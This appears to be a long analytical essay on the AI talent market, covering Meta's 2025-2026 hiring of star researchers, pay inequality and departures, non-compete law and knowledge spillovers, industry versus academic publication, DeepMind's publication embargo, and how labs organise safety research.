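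These engineers objected mainly to the work they were assigned, not to their pay. Many had probably never worked beside a TBD Lab researcher. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) also dates the collapse of Meta's engineering culture to around April 2026, about ten months after the hiring boom began. If pay gaps had been the main cause, we would expect the trouble to have spread through engineering the previous summer, when the offers were widely reported.

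The hiring boom may still have contributed indirectly to Meta's layoffs, which the Financial Times reported were meant to offset its AI spending. But researchers' pay was a small part of that spending. Even 50 recruits at $75 million a year each would have cost $3.75 billion, about 5% of Meta's planned capital investment for 2025. Data centres added far more to the pressure to cut jobs.

Staff evidently won some concessions by protesting, although many had already lost their jobs or their old teams. In a June memo, Zuckerberg admitted that Meta had made mistakes, said it would look for new roles for people reassigned to train models, and promised to reduce the number of staff per manager. That month Meta also partly withdrew a plan to record employees' computer use to train AI.

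### Departures after the launches

TBD Lab lost several of its best-known researchers in 2026. Ruoming Pang left for OpenAI after seven months. Jiahui Yu left soon after a model launch. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* had named Yu as one of the outside hires expected to lead the lab. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 9 September that Tulloch was leaving too, after about eleven months. Meta had announced its Muse assistant and a new family of models the day before.

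Pang's reported $200 million package did not keep him at Meta for more than seven months. If it vested evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million in that time and left $171 million behind. OpenAI may have made up the difference. If it did not, Pang gave up that money to leave Meta.

Tulloch's departure is less damaging to Meta than it looks. His reason for leaving was unclear, but Albergotti's source said Tulloch had postponed it until the launch succeeded, which suggests that he cared about finishing the project. A researcher who stays only until a model is ready may still be very valuable to a lab whose leader believes the next two years are decisive, as Zuckerberg said he did.

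The well-known departures alone also do not show that TBD Lab was losing people unusually fast. SignalFire found a four-year retention rate of about 52% among technology companies' engineers, which works out at roughly 15% leaving each year. At that rate, a team that grew from 50 to 100 members over a year would lose about eleven people. Knight, Pang, Yu and Tulloch account for four departures, and there were surely others that no reporter noticed. Meta could also still recruit. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company hired Metz in August 2026, seven months after he returned to OpenAI.

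At the end of June, Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and other staff from Virtue AI, a safety start-up. About three months later, it dismissed the people it had hired from there. Meta's spokesman blamed a clash of working styles, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026). Hiring an existing team evidently did not guarantee that it would fit in.

### How good are the models?

Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October 2026. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives Muse Wonder 44 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026) gives Anthropic's model 65. The score of 44 does not cover Muse Wonder Full, which Meta also offers, so Meta's best model may be closer to Anthropic's than these scores suggest.

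The gap of 21 points is large, but the two companies differ in too many ways to tell how much Amodei's or Zuckerberg's approach to pay contributed to it. Anthropic had a working team, a working codebase and several successful models before Meta started its new lab. Anthropic's staff were also becoming extremely rich, so the comparison is not between generous and modest pay.

The scores rule out the most optimistic version of Zuckerberg's case, in which a few dozen stars with enough computing power overtake the leaders within about a year. A weaker version, that the new hires helped Meta recover, could still be true, since Meta had no competitive model in mid-2025 and had a usable one by the following spring. Without them, the old team might have recovered from Llama 4 by itself, or Meta might have dropped out of the race.

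### Do stars keep their form when they move?

Zuckerberg's strategy depends on people doing as well at Meta as they did at OpenAI or Google. The best-known test of whether stars can do this comes from Wall Street. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. These analysts advised investors on which shares to buy, and counted as stars if investors voted them among the best in their field in an annual magazine poll. The study compared stars who changed banks with those who stayed.

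Star analysts who moved did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), by Groysberg, Nanda and Nitin Nohria, had earlier put the average fall at about 20%. The fall was largest for analysts who moved alone or joined a bank with a weaker research department. Those who moved to an equally good bank recovered after two years. Analysts who brought colleagues with them, or moved to a better bank, had no significant decline.

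Part of what looked like individual talent probably came from colleagues, data and familiar ways of working. An analyst who relied on a good junior to build financial models loses that help when moving alone.

It is hard to say which kind of bank Meta resembles. The extra computing power it promised recruits should have helped them. But its training software had just produced Llama 4, and the attempt to replace it failed, as we would expect if the recruits had depended on tools they could not bring. Meta reduced the problem by hiring some groups of former colleagues, such as Lucas Beyer's group from OpenAI.

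The biggest difference is that a decline would be harder for outsiders to measure in AI researchers than in analysts. Investors vote on analysts every year, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much Tulloch added to TBD Lab's models.

A later study from the same industry is closer to TBD Lab's situation because it looked at whole teams. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it found that past a certain point, adding more high performers made research teams' results marginally worse. That supports some caution about filling a lab with stars, though a marginal loss would matter little if the stars were much better than the people it would otherwise hire.

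### What happens when people learn their colleagues' pay

Pay gaps can also harm the people who are paid less. David Card, Alexandre Mas and colleagues studied this in *Inequality at Work* (2012), after a Californian newspaper put public employees' salaries online. They emailed a randomly chosen group of University of California staff about the website, and a few days later surveyed that group and staff who had not received the email. Roughly 6,400 people answered. About half of those who were emailed had used the site, compared with about a fifth of the others.

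Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job. Learning that they earned more than the median did not make other employees more satisfied. The email went to randomly chosen employees, so differences in ability or temperament cannot explain the result.

People's rank mattered more than the size of the gap. If rank is what hurts, Meta might limit the damage by placing its stars in their own lab, provided that people compare themselves mainly with their own team. Suppose a researcher has the sixth-highest pay in a team of 11. If five higher-paid stars join the team, the researcher drops from the middle to eleventh of 16. If the researcher instead ranks 501st in a whole organisation of 1,001 people, even fifty stars would push them only to 551st of 1,051, which is still close to the middle.

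That would be an argument for TBD Lab's isolation. But the University of California's pay gaps were far smaller than Meta's, and someone may react differently to a colleague who earns 100 times as much. Card and colleagues also measured whether people said they intended to look for a new job, and people who look for one don't always leave.

For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani hired 378 workers in India for a month of simple manufacturing and observed their work directly. They put the workers in teams of three, whose members made the same product but worked separately. In some teams everyone received the same daily wage, while in others, workers who had been more productive during a trial period earned slightly more.

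The equal-pay teams had different wage levels, so the researchers could compare two people with the same wage and similar ability, one whose teammates earned the same and one whose teammates earned more. Any difference between the two had to come from their teammates' pay.

When workers could not easily see how much their colleagues produced, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations, or nearly half the typical variation. Attendance fell by 18 percentage points, and workers gave up a day's wage each time they stayed at home to avoid the situation. Unequal pay also made teams worse at cooperating on tasks where cooperation would have earned everybody more.

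But in teams where workers could clearly see that the better-paid person produced more, unequal pay had no detectable effect on output, attendance or cooperation.

Meta's arrangements resemble the harmful condition. Staff could read about enormous pay packages in the newspapers, but TBD Lab hid its work and even its members' names. Some recruits had impressive records, and a colleague could reasonably accept that a co-creator of ChatGPT deserved more money. But colleagues could not see what the recruits were doing at Meta. They might have learned this from Muse Spark if Wang had carefully explained who built which part.

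The comparison with a lab is limited, and the 0.45 figure does not carry over. The workers did repetitive tasks for modest wages, and a month is a short time. A researcher who is unhappy about pay is more likely to stop volunteering ideas or to answer a recruiter's message than to stay at home, and neither shows up in an attendance record. The finding about cooperation probably carries over best, because research depends on people helping colleagues without being told to.

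If visibility matters as much at Meta as it did in the experiment, the company could reduce resentment without cutting anyone's pay. TBD Lab could present its failed and successful experiments to other teams, or credit individuals for parts of a model. Either step would make the lab's work less secret, and a departing employee could take what they learned to a rival.

### Other explanations for the trouble

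Reorganisation alone might have produced much of the unhappiness. A researcher who joined AGI Foundations in May 2025 could have come under Wang in June, seen the team broken up in August and been laid off in October. Each reorganisation brings a new manager and new priorities, and may end a project halfway through. People would probably have left even if Meta had made no expensive hires.

Llama 4's failure may also explain the departures. It damaged the old team's standing before the recruits arrived, and good researchers tend to leave a lab that is falling behind. The failure also caused the hiring boom, which is partly why departures and high offers rose together. That correlation alone doesn't show that the offers caused the departures.

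Meta had let anyone download its Llama models, but the new leaders questioned that policy and kept Muse Spark mostly inside Meta's own products. The Financial Times reported that Wang wanted to concentrate on better models, while other executives wanted to get AI products to users quickly. Someone who had joined Meta to publish and share models had reason to leave regardless of what their colleagues earned.

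People told CNBC that 70-hour weeks had become normal across Meta's AI teams by the end of 2025, which could wear out both newcomers and veterans.

These explanations account for most of the departures and protests at least as well as the pay gap does. The pay gap better explains the lobbying over raises in the summer of 2025. TBD Lab's hidden membership and the dispute over credit look like status problems, and the Applied AI revolt was about the work people had to do. Status and work assignments overlap, though, because an engineer ordered to label data loses interesting work and also learns how the company values them.

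### What data would settle the question

Meta could answer much of this from its own records of who earned what, who could see TBD Lab's work, who changed teams and who resigned. Suppose it sorted 800 existing researchers into four groups of 200, based on whether a much better-paid newcomer worked in the same speciality and whether they could use TBD Lab's code and results. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group who left within a year.

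| | Can use TBD Lab's work | Cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| No much better-paid newcomer in the same speciality | 10% | 14% |
| Much better-paid newcomer in the same speciality | 12% | 22% |

Here, a large pay gap raises departures by only two points among people with access, but by eight points among people without it. This would mean that pay and status differences worsen each other's effects, and that sharing the lab's work would prevent most of the harm. If the bottom row read 20% and 24% instead, the pay gap would add ten points in both columns, and sharing the work would not help much. Outsiders could at best see the overall departure rate, which would be 14.5% in the first case and 17% in the second, and they could not identify the cause from either figure.

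Real groups would differ in other ways. Meta recruited stars in specialities that rivals also wanted, so people in those fields would have had more outside offers anyway. Comparing each group's departures before and after June 2025 would help, as would counting the offers people received.

Meta could isolate the effect of reassignment by comparing engineers it moved to data labelling with similar engineers it left in place. The comparison would work best where the choice was arbitrary, for instance if Meta moved only one of two teams doing the same job. If resignations rose as much among transferred staff who had no contact with highly paid researchers as among those who did, it would be hard to attribute the rise to the pay gap.

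Resignations are also an incomplete measure, because people who stay may stop cooperating. Records of shared code, comments on colleagues' work and requests for help between teams could show whether cooperation fell after the recruits arrived.

Access to TBD Lab's results would be the easiest thing to test, because Meta would not have to change anyone's pay. It could give access to half of its other research teams, chosen at random, and to the rest six months later. If the teams with early access shared more of their own work and lost fewer people, Meta would know that part of the resentment had come from secrecy.

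## Whether movement between companies spreads knowledge or closes research off

Meta hid TBD Lab's work from other staff, which made it harder for anyone who left to take the lab's training methods to a rival. Economists who study job moves often welcome such leaks because they spread useful methods to more companies. Researchers who study AI as a science worry that companies hire people out of universities and then publish little of their work. Both can be right, since rivals learn from people who move between companies even though the public may learn less when researchers leave universities.

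### What people carry from one company to the next

In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian asked why Silicon Valley had overtaken Route 128, a cluster of technology companies outside Boston. According to Stanford Law School, she thought a key difference was that people in Silicon Valley moved from company to company while people along Route 128 stayed put. In a 2014 interview quoted in Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny*, she said that people who move on from a start-up "carry on the knowledge and the know-how", which they combine with other skills.

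Much of what an AI researcher knows comes from failed experiments that never appear in a paper. The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta* reports that all eight people who wrote the 2017 transformer paper left Google, seven to found companies and one to join OpenAI. Their design was public, but they also knew what they had tried before settling on it.

Saxenian thought the difference between Silicon Valley and Route 128 was mainly cultural. Gilson (1999) proposed a legal explanation in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*. California has refused since the nineteenth century to enforce contracts that stop people from practising a lawful trade, while Massachusetts enforced non-compete clauses. A Route 128 company could therefore keep an engineer from joining a competitor, but a Silicon Valley company had to show that the engineer had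 taken a trade secret. Saxenian wrote that early lawsuits of this kind proved "inconclusive or protracted", and most Silicon Valley companies came to accept high turnover as a normal part of business.

The San Francisco Fed, part of the US central bank, notes that movement between companies may help a region innovate while harming individual companies. Suppose ten companies each discover one technique a year, worth $10 million to a company if no other company has it. If nobody moves, each company gains $10 million. If departing staff spread every technique to four other companies, competition might reduce the value of each technique to $6 million per company, but every company would then have five techniques, worth $30 million in total.

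A company that stopped its own staff from leaving while still hiring from the others would do slightly better, with $34 million. Each company therefore has a reason to use non-compete clauses, even though all ten would be worse off if they all did. This is the best argument for a law like California's, which takes that choice away from companies.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

Michigan offers a better test of the law's effect than a comparison of California and Massachusetts, which differ in too many other ways. Michigan banned non-compete clauses in 1905 and repealed the ban in March 1985 as part of a wider reform of competition law, apparently by accident. Two Michigan lawyers who worked on non-compete cases at the time said they knew of nobody who had lobbied for the change or expected it.

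Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who were active in Michigan, or in other states that did not enforce noncompete clauses, before the repeal. A patent usually names the inventor's employer, so they counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They then compared the change in Michigan with the change in the other states. For example, if the rate of moves had risen by 10% in Michigan and 37% in the other states, Michigan's rate would have fallen by about 20% relative to theirs.

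The study estimated a fall of 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, which it treated separately because that industry's booms and slumps could have distorted the result. The fall was larger for inventors with company-specific skills and for those in narrow technical fields. That suggests non-compete clauses would restrict frontier researchers more than most programmers. A web developer at an AI lab could take a job at a bank, but someone who specialises in training very large models has few possible employers apart from direct rivals.

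Not all companies stayed keen on the clauses. One lawyer told Marx and colleagues that Michigan employers liked having a "hiring shield" but came to realise they had lost a "hiring sword", because the same law stopped them from recruiting.

Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional disadvantage?* that non-compete clauses also pushed some inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce them. The effect was stronger among inventors who collaborated more and whose work had more influence.

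*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) uses changes in state law to test whether non-compete clauses help innovation, since companies that expect to lose staff may spend less on research. Companies invested more in research when the clauses became easier to enforce, but the number of patents fell, and further analysis indicated that this was a real loss of innovation. Inventors also changed jobs less and founded fewer companies, and the evidence suggests that knowledge spread more slowly.

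This strongly supports Gilson's side of the argument, although patents are a poor measure of what frontier labs discover. A lab may prefer to keep a training method secret instead of patenting it, because rivals could eventually learn how the method works from the patent application.

### What companies gain by hiring AI staff

Research on AI workers gives more tentative support. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to examine whether listed American companies benefit from hiring AI staff from companies that employ many of them. They scored each company by the average share of AI workers at the firms it recruited from, weighted by the number of recruits from each. A company that hired eight AI workers from a firm where 1% of staff worked on AI, and two from a firm where 6% did, would score 2%.

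Companies with higher scores had higher sales than others in the same industry with similar staff, equipment and materials. Doubling the score was associated with a small increase in sales, roughly 0.35%. Wang and colleagues consider this large for the number of people involved, because AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce.

Successful companies may simply be better at recruiting from good places. To address this, the study also predicted companies' scores from how strictly the states they hired from enforced non-compete clauses, and the effect remained positive. The results about recruits' previous companies are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues concluded that the benefits came mainly from hiring people from companies with few layers of management and from companies that experiment a lot.

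But they measured flatness by dividing a company's staff by its number of management levels, and they counted at most twelve levels. A company with 120,000 employees and twelve levels therefore scores 10,000, while a 40-person start-up with four levels scores 10. The finding may mean only that companies learn most by hiring from large employers, whereas Saxenian described people moving between start-ups.

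### What public research loses

Researchers publish less after they leave universities for industry, which supports the opposing view that movement closes research off. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and pay for 42,000 AI researchers. The share who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry then wrote 65% fewer papers a year. They also obtained 530% more patents, but from a low base, and their chance of obtaining one in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

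Most research on this subject tracks people only through their papers, so it can't follow those who stop publishing, even though they are the most important people to follow. The Census link let Akcigit and colleagues see where people worked even after they stopped publishing.

The totals suggest that the gap in papers per researcher between universities and industry has grown. Industry employed about half of AI researchers at the start of the period and produced 27% of the papers. By the end it employed more than two-thirds of the researchers and produced 32% of the papers. On a rough calculation, a university researcher accounted for 2.5 times as many papers as an industry researcher at the start and 4.5 times as many at the end.

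*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer scientists to estimate how many public papers are lost when researchers move to top technology companies. It estimates a loss of about 1,000 papers on AI each year, and 2,000 in other areas of computer science. The number of missing papers is an imperfect measure of lost knowledge, because some of them would have mattered little, and companies have also released software and models that university researchers use.

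Students also lose something when professors leave for industry. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) identified 211 AI professors at North American universities who left fully or partly for industry between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups. Gofman and Jin then looked at how many students from the affected universities later founded AI companies.

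When a university had lost unusually many tenured AI professors (a one-standard-deviation increase in departures) four to six years before a class graduated, nearly 5% fewer graduates in that class founded AI companies. Their companies also raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less on average. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect. Gofman and Jin argue that those students had already had a chance to learn from the professors, whereas most of the earlier departures happened before the students enrolled.

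They also tested several other explanations. Students founded fewer AI companies but not fewer software companies of other kinds, which is evidence against a general decline in the university or its city. The universities also attracted no fewer doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships. The most plausible remaining explanation is that students learned less about AI. However, the number of founders is a narrow measure, because a university could produce fewer founders and still produce as many good scientists as before.

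Universities also do work that companies have less reason to do. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that as data, computing power and skilled staff become concentrated in private laboratories, universities find it harder to reproduce or challenge companies' results. Losing one paper that would have exposed a flaw in a widely used model could matter more than losing hundreds of others.

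### Do companies narrow the questions?

The claim that companies narrow research is harder to test than the claim that they publish less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It counts a paper as industry-funded if the acknowledgements name a company. The share of such papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

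Industry-funded papers tended to cite newer work and to cite one another. Someone who relies on them may miss older ideas or ideas that companies have no use for. However, the tendency to cite other industry-funded papers was only about 2%, and some of it could be because companies fund particular subjects, since two papers on large language models will probably cite each other whoever paid for them. The data also end in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot show how the boom has affected research.

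Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,250 papers with accompanying code, from four areas of AI, to see whether the way academics work had changed. University researchers have traditionally treated code as a means to a paper, whereas companies value code that other people can use. Purely academic teams still wrote most of the papers and worked differently from companies. Teams with members from both universities and companies worked more like companies, and their papers and code were more successful.

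Companies therefore seem to influence academic habits mainly through joint projects. It is less clear that this harms anyone. Well-maintained code helps other researchers check a result, which is one of the purposes of open science. Mixed teams may also do well because companies choose the strongest academics as partners. Since every paper in the sample had code attached, the study provides no evidence about work that companies keep to themselves.

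Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, found that academic and industrial papers on language processing grew more alike between 2000 and 2022. This could be an encouraging sign that ideas flow freely between the two, or a worrying one that universities have begun to work on whatever interests companies. Similarity alone isn't enough to tell which, because both would produce it.

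### Why company papers can do well while the people who move do worse

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that companies' papers were more influential on average than universities' over the previous decade. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Zhao and colleagues cite research finding that industrial teams also produce more disruptive work on language processing, although universities lead on novel topics.

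Yet researchers' work seems to become less novel and have less impact after they move to companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, and also found that the work became less disruptive as researchers spent more time in industry. Their study covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies.

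A paper is disruptive in this sense if later researchers cite it instead of the work it was based on. The usual index takes the number of later papers that cite it but not its sources, subtracts the number that cite both, and divides the result by the number that cite either or both. If 50 later papers cite only the new paper, 30 cite it along with its sources, and 20 cite only the sources, the index is 0.2. The index ranges from –1 to 1.

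The findings are compatible because companies hire people who were already well above average. Suppose a university system has 100 researchers who each write the same number of papers. Ten of them average 40 citations per paper and the other 90 average 10. A company hires the ten, and their average then falls to 30.

| Average citations per paper | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
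| The ten who move | 40 | 30 |
| The 90 who stay | 10 | 10 |
| All university researchers | 13 | 10 |
| All company researchers | – | 30 |
| Everyone | 13 | 12 |

A comparison between teams would show that company papers get three times as many citations as university papers, while following the same researchers through their careers would show that everyone who moved lost a quarter of their citations. Both results would be correct, but only the second is evidence about the effect of moving. The first doesn't support the claim that companies improve researchers' work, because it reflects whom they hired.

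Real companies do select in this way. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. Companies may also publish only their best results, which would raise their average further. If so, tighter publication rules could make a lab look more influential per paper while the public learned less from it.

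Comparing a researcher's work before and after a move can also mislead. A researcher whose papers usually receive 20 citations may write one that receives 200, get a job offer because of it, and then return to 20. The job would appear to have damaged her work even if it had no effect. Miserocchi and colleagues found that successful papers lead to moves often enough to matter. They compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company within one to three years by two to six percentage points.

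Luck probably does not explain the whole decline. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* reports that an earlier study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), found that citations at first rose after a move. If companies were just hiring people after a lucky year, we would expect citations to fall immediately. An early rise followed by a decline fits better with researchers who arrive with good ideas, get more computing power to pursue them, and are gradually drawn into work on products.

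A less gloomy possibility is that researchers who move keep doing excellent work and their employers keep the best of it secret. Citations cannot distinguish this from a real decline in ability or ambition. The result for the public is much the same, since nobody outside the company can build on the secret work, but a rival that hires the researcher would gain someone who still does excellent work.

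### Who learns when a researcher moves

If a university researcher discovers how to train a model with 5% less computing power and publishes the method, any lab or student can use it. If a researcher at OpenAI discovers it and OpenAI keeps it secret, only OpenAI benefits. If she then moves to Anthropic, two companies know the method, and after a few more moves perhaps all the frontier labs do. Students and university researchers may still not know it exists.

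Saxenian and Gilson can be right that movement between companies made Silicon Valley more innovative, and Jurowetzki and colleagues can also be right to worry about public science. The know-how that Silicon Valley engineers carried was useful if it reached somebody who could build a product with it, even if it never became public.

The benefits also depend on where people go. Akcigit and colleagues found that young researchers leaving universities went mainly to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. If knowledge circulates among a few large companies, start-ups gain less than they did in Saxenian's account. Those figures predate the rapid growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, and researchers have since founded many companies. But training a frontier model still takes a great deal of money, so fewer people can use what a departing researcher knows.

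### DeepMind's turn towards products

Google DeepMind is an especially clear case of a lab becoming more guarded, because it had been so open. It made its name with published research such as AlphaFold and AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI research. Nolan says the aim was to stop competitors from benefiting from DeepMind's research.

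DeepMind researchers found it harder to publish valuable techniques and work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products. Withholding a technique mostly slows competitors, but if the company doesn't disclose a weakness, users may keep relying on a product it knows is flawed. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

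People who worked at DeepMind say the lab's purpose changed as well as its rules. A former engineer told Nolan that those who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors during the previous year. Some went to Gemini, but others went to projects on enzymes, genomics and nuclear fusion, or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

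Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for scientific research, so it has not given up on science. Researchers who wanted to do open-ended work on language models probably have the most reason to be disappointed, since language models are where Google most needs products. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

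The three current and two former employees cited by Nolan also mentioned large cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Five people are too few to show how common each motive was. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's recruitment weakened at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive. That is plausible, because many scientists will accept lower pay if they can publish. But strong rival offers and the shift to products came in the same period, and either could have had the same effect.

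### Embargoes, non-compete clauses and lawsuits

DeepMind has used non-compete clauses of six to twelve months in Britain, which would be void in California. According to the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, the only other states to have had comparable bans are Oklahoma, North Dakota and Minnesota. A DeepMind researcher in London may therefore have to wait up to a year to join Anthropic, while a colleague in California could do so without that delay.

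The delay protects DeepMind more when knowledge goes out of date quickly. If a training method loses half its value in a year, a twelve-month clause halves what the rival gains from it, and a six-month clause reduces the gain by about 29%. The researcher's general skill loses value more slowly, so the rival still has good reason to make the offer.

A publication embargo, by contrast, affects people who learn from papers but not those who learn by hiring. When researchers can move freely and publish little, secrecy therefore keeps knowledge from the public more effectively than from rival companies. Suppose DeepMind delays a paper by six months and one of its authors in California joins OpenAI in the first week. The author cannot legally hand over trade secrets but will still know which approaches are promising, which gives OpenAI a lead of almost six months over every university.

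Companies can also sue when they suspect departing staff of taking secrets. In August 2025 xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. The following month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In the best-known earlier case, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, alleged in 2017 that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving and that Uber had benefited from them. Uber settled in 2018 by giving Waymo shares then worth about $245 million.

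Both disputes involved alleged copying, which leaves a record. It is much harder to prove that someone used a secret they remembered. In some states, a company can argue that a former employee would inevitably reveal its secrets in a new job, and ask a court to block the move. California's courts have rejected that argument, so companies there cannot use trade-secret law as a substitute for a non-compete clause. Lawsuits may still discourage legal moves, because few researchers want to spend a year responding to one.

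### Does fear of losing staff cause the secrecy?

Labs were becoming secretive before the 2025 hiring boom, so the boom cannot have started the trend. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety, more than two years before Meta's hiring drive. DeepMind's stricter rules were also in place before that drive began. Labs were already competing for staff, however, so fear of losing researchers to rivals may have contributed.

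Commercial rivalry could explain both secrecy and poaching. Once language models became valuable products, each lab had more reason to hide its own methods and to hire people who knew its rivals' methods. Secrecy and poaching would then rise together even if neither caused the other. Secrecy also makes poaching more worthwhile, because a lab cannot learn unpublished methods by reading a rival's papers.

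A lab that fears losing researchers should limit what its own employees can see, as Meta did with TBD Lab, because researchers who leave still know what is in their unpublished papers. Restricting papers makes more sense if the lab fears that competitors will learn from them. DeepMind's review and embargo of papers fit this second motive better, while its non-compete clauses fit the first.

Fear of losing staff could still reduce publication indirectly, because recruiters use papers to decide whom to approach. Meta's recruiters used papers and citation counts, and Miserocchi and colleagues found that an accepted paper makes a move to a top company more likely. But a lab that bans publication becomes less attractive to scientists. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether a lab recruits mainly from universities or from rivals.

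A change in the law could distinguish these explanations, as it did in Michigan. In 2023 the British government proposed limiting non-compete clauses to three months. Such a limit would make DeepMind's London researchers easier to hire away without changing how strongly Gemini competes with ChatGPT. DeepMind's researchers in California, who were already free to leave, would be a natural comparison group.

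Suppose that before the change DeepMind approved 80% of the papers submitted by each group. If approvals then fell to 60% in London and 75% in California, the extra 15-point fall in London would suggest that fear of departures was limiting publication. If both fell to 75%, rivalry or some other shared cause would be the better explanation. But DeepMind might apply one policy everywhere, and approvals would then move together whatever the reason. In that case, checking whether the London teams lost access to colleagues' code and results would be more useful.

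Comparing teams that work on different subjects would be another way to test why DeepMind blocks papers, and it needs no new law. Some teams lose many people but do work that matters little to Google's main products, while others lose hardly anyone but work on features that compete directly with ChatGPT. If DeepMind blocks more papers from the first group, fear of departures is probably the stronger motive. If it blocks more from the second, rivalry probably is. DeepMind could make this comparison now using its own review records, particularly if reviewers wrote down why they delayed each paper.

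## How labs divide safety work from capability work

When a lab makes it harder to publish findings about weaknesses in its products, as DeepMind did, the public depends more on someone inside the company to act on them. Safety researchers can do this more easily if they have enough computing power and the authority to delay a release. Whether they have these depends on their position in the organisation, and labs have tried three main arrangements.

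### Three ways to organise safety research

A lab can set up a separate safety team with its own managers, hiring budget and share of computing power. The best reason is that safety research often takes longer to produce results than product work. A team that has to request computing time for each project will usually lose it to a team launching a model next month, so a reserved share protects research on problems that are still a few years away. Members of a separate team can also criticise a model without criticising their own manager's product. These teams typically fail by becoming isolated, and may write good papers that the people training the next model never read, or hear about a release too late to change it.

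A lab can instead place safety researchers in the teams that build its models, where they can influence a model before training begins. Removing material on making pathogens from the training data, for example, may take a few days before a run starts. After three months of training, it may mean repeating the run. But product work may take up these researchers' time. Their managers are responsible for launch dates, so the researchers may focus on problems that would embarrass the company next month and neglect those that would only appear in more capable models.

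Under the third arrangement, a lab presents safety as the purpose of the whole company. If the people who control budgets and releases care about safety, researchers do not have to fight them for resources. But such a company may have no one able to say no. Its leaders may believe they must build the most capable models to influence how others build theirs. Almost any release can then count as serving the mission, and anyone who objects has to argue with colleagues who think they are already being careful.

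| | Separate safety team | Safety staff in model teams | Safety as the company's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Have their own managers and hiring budget | Report to the managers who build the model | Work across the company, usually with some specialist teams |
| Computing power | Reserved share | Comes from the model team's budget | Company leaders decide |
| Authority over releases | Can recommend a delay, but needs leaders to grant a veto | Can shape a model early, but the model team's manager decides | Company leaders decide, guided by the stated purpose |
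| Typical failure | Isolation | Absorption into product work | No one able to say no |

### The departures that founded Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders all left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Information, and started the company the following year. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela had been its vice-president of safety and policy. Others in the group had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model.

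Anthropic began with people who could train large models as well as people who studied their risks. Safety specialists alone would have depended on another lab for models to study. The founders argued that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, and that a careful company at the frontier could set an example for others. One objection is that the founders also gave OpenAI another rival, which put more pressure on both companies to release models quickly.

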